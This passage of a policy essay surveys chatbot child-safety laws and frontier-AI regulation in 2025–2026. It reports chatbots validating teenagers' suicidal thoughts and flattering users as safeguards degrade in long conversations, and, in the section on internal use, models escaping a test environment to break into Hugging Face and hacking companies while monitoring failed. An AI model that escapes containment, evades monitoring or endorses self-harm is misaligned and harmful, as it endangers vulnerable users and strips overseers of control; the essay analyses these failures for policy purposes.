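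SB 243, which Newsom signed instead, applies to users of all ages. A company must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish the details, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

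A company can meet most of these duties by following a procedure, even if the procedure sometimes fails. The Chamber of Progress, which had opposed AB 1064, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". Common Sense Media and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for the bill after legislators removed outside audits and weakened other protections. The pediatricians feared that parents would believe their children were safer than they were.

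### Harm without an attacker

Unlike red-teamers, distressed teenagers usually aren't trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. According to the lawsuit, as reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.

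Another case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a judge rejected the company's First Amendment defence and let the case go ahead under product liability law. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the guardrails had been adequate. The Assembly committee lists other cases, including the suicide of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. These cases rest mostly on allegations, and it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbots.

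OpenAI responded to such cases on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*. The article on Adam's case quotes the post's main admission, that some of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. The safeguard works early in a conversation, when an ordinary test would check it, but can fail later, for the people who use the chatbot most.

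OpenAI's admission fits the finding that models tend to stay consistent with the text before them. After hundreds of sympathetic messages, another is more consistent than a sudden change of tone. Training on human preferences, the same kind of training that teaches a model to refuse, can make this worse. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so this training can also teach a model to go along with a user's despair. The committee cites Cheng and colleagues, who reported in Science in March 2026 that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did.

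Account monitoring also has problems. After an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI found that the killer had opened a second account. The company had banned the first one eight months earlier over posts about gun violence, but had not told the Canadian police.

### Whether long conversations have become safer

OpenAI reported progress within two months of its admission. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites company figures from October 2025 showing that the share of acceptable answers about suicide rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI also said the updated model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

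Outside testers were less impressed. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford mental health laboratory published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using accounts set up for teenagers. They found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but that all four often missed signs of other mental health conditions. In conversations of a realistic length for teenagers, performance "degraded dramatically", according to the report, as quoted by Dupré in *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

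OpenAI made a further update in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to notice warning signs that build up gradually, and introduces "safety summaries", short, temporary notes that carry serious concerns from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively.

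These percentages are hard to interpret because the post does not give the starting rates. Rises from 10% to 15% and from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%. OpenAI chose difficult cases for the tests, so even the starting rates would not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The company calls the problem a difficult, long-term challenge.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before and after the launch, and its October assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rated the new version an "unacceptable risk". Americans for Responsible Innovation quote its finding that ChatGPT did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter laws, and its rating is a judgement rather than a failure rate. Still,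 these tests came after the May update, and recommending a hotline is one of the simplest things a safeguard can do. ChatGPT probably handles long conversations better than it did in 2025, but not well enough for a teenager in crisis to depend on it.

Better results may be possible in products with a narrower purpose. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. It rates one of the most popular as an unacceptable risk but also describes a safer design.

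### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

After the veto, OpenAI and Common Sense Media each proposed a California ballot measure on children and AI. In January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require companies to estimate users' ages and prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependence. The alliance was a surprise because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* points out. Other child safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and one, Children Now, said the measure was full of loopholes. The partners put the measure on hold.

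Legislators used its framework for SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The bill passed on 31 August 2026 by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires "reasonable measures to prevent" 14 kinds of output, including most of the harms in AB 1064, romantic talk, excessive flattery and claims to be conscious.

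| | AB 1064 | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, October 2025 | Signed, October 2025 | Signed, September 2026; main duties start July 2027 |
| Standard | Chatbot "not foreseeably capable" of six harms | A suicide and self-harm protocol; reasonable measures against sexual content for minors | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output |
| Long use | No time limit | Break reminder every three hours for minors | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
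| Outside checks | None | Annual report to the state | Independent audit every two years |
| What families can recover | Compensation and punitive damages | Compensation or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Compensation |

Before releasing a chatbot or changing it substantially, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes only the duty to alert parents, but the law lets a company offer the crisis line instead.

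The time limits are the part of the law that most directly addresses the weakening of safeguards in long conversations. They are also easy to enforce, because a program can measure an hour exactly but cannot recognise every sentence that might encourage self-harm. But a child can still switch to another company's chatbot, and harm can occur within an hour.

Memory was a harder issue. According to AB 1064's findings, personalised memory deepens children's dependence on chatbots. O'Leary (2026) argues in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns. SB 1119 turns off memory of past conversations by default but lets companies keep information they need for the child's safety. This seems a sensible compromise and probably allows OpenAI's safety summaries. Companies that turn memory on by default for users aged 16 and over must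 have effective guardrails to keep their safety measures from weakening.

The trade groups also objected to SB 1119, but mainly to its cost and unclear terms. According to the Assembly committee, the groups found "excessively sycophantic" too subjective, and legislators replaced it with a rule against praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". The coalition also called one category, severe psychological harm to a reasonable child, nearly impossible to interpret. The first audits are not due until January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

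A late-June version of the bill would have let families seek punitive damages, but the final law does not. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that late amendments narrowed families' right to sue and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to reach Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and it is unclear whether OpenAI influenced the changes.

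Companies can comply by taking reasonable measures, but courts will have to decide what is reasonable. The auditors will check whether a company has adopted suitable policies, followed them and tested its safeguards, but the law sets no maximum failure rate for chatbots. SB 1119 may also leave a gap in protection in 2027, because it deletes SB 243's special protections for minors, apparently from January, six months before its own main duties begin.

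The committee notes that New York legislators passed a chatbot bill in 2026 that builds on AB 1064's language, and that some California children's groups wanted SB 1119 to adopt parts of that bill.

### A national duty of care

No federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. On 30 November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress create a duty of care requiring companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. The proposal would also require companies to test their chatbots for risks to minors and publish the results.

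Like AB 1064, the proposal relies on what a company can foresee. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably harm them, whereas a duty of care would let a company keep offering it if the company took reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Testing would then help a careful company defend itself in court, although it would still count against one that found a problem and ignored it.

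Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that such a law would probably have led OpenAI to find and fix the failures in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. That is uncertain because OpenAI was already testing for similar problems. The law would mainly add a requirement to publish the test results and a penalty for launching despite the problems found.

The right to sue is also less useful against a bankrupt company, because families may recover little while the company's technology can continue under another owner. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. For families with claims, a duty to test and fix a chatbot before release would be worth more than a right to compensation afterwards.

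## Legal duties or developers' own commitments

California's chatbot laws protect individual children, but rules for the most capable models, often called frontier models, mostly concern catastrophes such as a biological attack. In late 2026 these frontier rules ranged from binding laws to promises that companies had signed at the White House. A rule can require a result, such as safeguards that work to some standard. It can also require a process for testing and managing safeguards, disclosure of what the tests find, or payment to people a model harms. Results are the hardest to require by law because every safeguard sometimes fails, and most rules so far rely on process and disclosure.

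### The rules already in force

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it was the first law of its kind in the United States and took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which, according to another law firm, Latham & Watkins, explains how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

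SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards. Each company writes its own framework and must follow it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can therefore comply by promising little and doing what it promised. It has some reason to promise more, because the frameworks are published and customers and journalists can compare them.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Under the code, a company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and leaves a safety margin. Its safeguards must be robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and hostile retraining, taking into account how it releases the model. This is close to requiring a result, but the code sets no numerical threshold for "robust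 enough", and the company is the first to judge whether its safeguards qualify. A strict reading would be very hard for developers of open-weight models to meet, since Hossain and colleagues found no defence that withstood full-strength tampering.

Companies that don't sign the voluntary code must still obey the AI Act. Meta, which refused to sign, has to show the European Commission in some other way that it complies. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

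The US has no comparable law. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process, run by the National Security Agency, for measuring how well models can hack. Developers can also choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to Alston & Bird. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licensing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials completed the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that they had not published it.

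The order sets no requirements for safeguards. Testing a model's hacking ability can show that it needs strong safeguards, but not whether it has them.

The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both doubt that the system is voluntary and call it licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* cites the recall of Fable 5 and the restricted release of GPT-5.6. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress, which the order does not claim to have. Companies therefore carry much of the burden of licensing without its usual benefits, such as a published standard and a right of appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" that proceeds company by company.

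### The federal bill that OpenAI supports

OpenAI backs a more formal system, the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report cited by Rubio-Licht. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and it places heavier duties on larger companies:

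- Any developer that releases such a model must publish a report on it, including the results of its risk assessments.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a government-licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months on whether its safeguards are adequate.

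Safeguards are adequate under the bill if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody has enough experience of such events to reliably tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The test also allows weaker safeguards on a more useful model, even if better ones would cost very little.

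The verifier's power is limited too. A company faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it refuses to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its findings. The bill sets no explicit fine for leaving a problem unfixed, although the Commerce Department's later rules might add one. But if the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, the matter must go to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

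The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The order would have to describe the danger with reasonable precision, state the conditions for lifting the suspension and describe a fix if one exists. A first order could last at most 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic got 90 minutes and no technical details. The bill would make this procedure the government's only legal way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

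The bill does not cover many of the harms that guardrails are meant to prevent. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Help with a weapon counts only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber, so GAO's scenario with explosives probably would not qualify.

Information that is already public doesn't count either, unless the only other source is another AI model. Without this exception, every poorly guarded release would raise the baseline of what is already public. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted has this weakness.

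The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, which would probably displace much of SB 53. The bill exempts state laws that protect children. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees in July. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### A standards body and a White House accord

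In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed that a specialist body test frontier models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, regardless of where it was developed.

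A compulsory pass mark would require developers to achieve a result, but Hassabis does not propose a particular mark. His examples of tests cover dangerous abilities, deception, and attempts by AI agents to bypass guardrails. He does not mention testing how long safeguards withstand human attackers, which the UK AI Security Institute already does. He wants the body to develop its own secret tests so that developers cannot tune their models to pass. This precaution is sensible because some guardrail models did badly on Young's unfamiliar prompts.

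Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026. The leading companies were still discussing it in September. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the body because it is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to an industry regulator. That authority was written for the securities business, so compulsory AI tests would probably still need a new law.

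On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes promises to the White House about independent audits and internal controls. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the promises are not legally enforceable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, before the January dates they had set for control standards and board reviews.

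| Rule or proposal | What it requires of safeguards | Who judges them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Process and disclosure | The company, under its own published framework | In force |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Process, plus robustness suited to the risk | The company first, then the European Commission | In force |
| June 2026 executive order | Nothing directly; voluntary tests of hacking ability | Nobody | In effect, but details unpublished |
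| FRONTIER Act | Process, disclosure and benefits that outweigh the risks | Licensed verifiers | Introduced, not passed |
| Hassabis's standards body | Eventually a pass mark, not yet defined | An industry-funded body | Proposed |
| Joint Commitment | Process | Auditors the companies hire | Signed, not legally binding |

Unlike California's chatbot laws, none of these gives victims a new right to compensation from the developer. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that governments could do more to hold companies responsible for the risks they create. An advantage of liability is that lawmakers don't have to define a good guardrail in advance. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find whatever safeguard prevents the most harm for the money. But no company could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic, and victims might never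 learn which model an attacker had used.

### Companies that ask for regulation

The heads of the leading laboratories have called for stricter rules. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Huamani and Chan report that Anthropic committed to this immediately and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. Elon Musk wanted the leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release.

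AI leaders made a second round of appeals on 30 November, described in *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei suggested that Congress could require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block a model's training or release. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for each company to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Such proof can only mean strong evidence, and somebody would have to decide how much is enough.

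David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. The writer at AEI likewise fears that licensing would protect established companies from newcomers, and would rather let standards develop from experience.

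Cost is a good reason to exempt small companies, and the FRONTIER Act largely exempts them. A start-up would not need a licensed verifier until it had spent $10 billion on AI over three years. The critics have a better case against an agreed slowdown, which could preserve the leading companies' advantage. Olson (2026) notes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic issued its warnings while preparing to sell shares at an expected valuation of $2 trillion. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere, but also that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business.

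A company can be right about a rule it supports for selfish reasons, so it is more useful to look at what the rule would cost its supporters. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for government power to block dangerous models and for penalties tied to global revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of $1 million a day for a year would total $365 million, or about 0.7% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion. Anthropic is therefore asking for rules that could hurt it, although strict licensing might hurt smaller rivals more.

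The administration has resisted new laws. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" two days after Amodei's first essay, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement as of 2 December.

Companies can act before Congress does. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a company that delays alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, and it can end the delay whenever it likes. These problems are a better argument for binding rules than the companies' good intentions are, because a law can impose the same burden on all of them.

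### Who should judge the safeguards

A good reason not to leave developers to judge their own guardrails is that outsiders have repeatedly found weaknesses where developers' own figures looked good. GAO obtained a viable plan for an attack from ChatGPT in a test where OpenAI found fault with only three answers, and Nasr and colleagues broke defences whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks. Many people instead cite the fact that guardrails fail, but that alone doesn't justify outside judgment, since an outside inspector can't build a perfect safeguard either.

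Outside evaluators also have to be independent. Anthropic has named METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator, but Olson reports that sceptics object to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that independent audits would remain "company-controlled" until companies made firm, public commitments. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few powerful laboratories in one country agreeing on the rules.

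The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but each company would still choose its own. A verifier that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling mortgage bonds paid for the ratings. A regulator could remove much of this incentive by assigning verifiers to companies.

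Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the right people, and a duty to fix what the testers find. That duty is the main thing missing from the FRONTIER Act.

### Models in use inside the laboratories

Companies use their newest models themselves before anyone else can. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned in September that these models often run without important safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes Chan as saying that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan considered missing safeguards a possible factor in some recent incidents but did not name a specific incident.

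Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged such gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the classifiers and monitoring used on the public versions.

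Testers sometimes have a good reason to turn safeguards off. A test of a model's hacking ability would mostly measure the safety classifiers if they were left running. But without those safeguards, testers need other protection, such as a network with no internet connection and a monitor that can stop the test. Published results can also mislead because, as Alan Chan pointed out, companies' safety tests may not reflect the conditions in which they use their models.

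The June order and Hassabis's proposal do little about this, because their 30-day windows open shortly before release, by which time a company may have been using the model internally for months. California's *SB 53* and the FRONTIER Act both require large developers to send the government regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. But under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified on that ground. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition and gives companies 72 hours to report.

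Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more information about internal use. The case for mandatory reporting is particularly strong for models used inside a laboratory, where customers and outside researchers cannot notice a missing safeguard.

### Requiring what nobody can build

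Some people draw the opposite conclusion from fallible guardrails, that no law can require what developers are unable to build. This objection is sound against a demand for zero failures, such as the one officials reportedly made over Fable 5, but none of the rules and proposals in the table requires zero failures. Developers can publish a framework, give an auditor access and report an incident even if their classifiers are imperfect.

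Measurement is a more serious difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that the most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. Tabassi also told Huamani and Chan that regulation will have less power without scientifically valid tests.

This limits what a law can require today, but existing methods are good enough for a start. The UK AI Security Institute already measures the hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's bounties produce a similar figure. A regulator could require every large developer to publish such a figure, obtained by outside testers under the same conditions. It could set a minimum later, once it knew what the better companies achieve. Basing the minimum on experience would also answer part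 of AEI's objection. However, companies might focus on the subjects the test covers and neglect the rest, as they already seem to have done with subjects other than biology.

### Spending the effort elsewhere

If safeguards on models can never be fully reliable, governments could concentrate on limiting who gets access, catching misuse and making society harder to harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

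People who otherwise agree on little support resilience. Anthropic (2026) devotes one of the two parts of its policy framework to making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. The June order does more for resilience than for safeguards. It sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, and is meant to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

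Resilience works whichever model an attacker uses. Access limits and account monitoring work only on closed models, but they are still useful for the most dangerous abilities, which appear first in those models.

This does not mean that resilience can replace guardrails. A hospital may take months to install a software patch, and vaccinating a country can take even longer. Guardrails are most valuable where other defences are slowest, which is one reason to make them strictest for biology. Resilience also does little to help a suicidal teenager who confides only in a chatbot.

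How to divide the effort depends partly on how fast the danger is growing. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, institutions have some time to adapt, and spending money on them will be worthwhile. If Amodei and Altman are right that the danger is growing quickly, the extra months that a good safeguard provides are more valuable. Governments can use those months only if defenders get the new abilities before open-weight models catch up. The June order allows for this, since developers and the government can choose trusted partners for early access.
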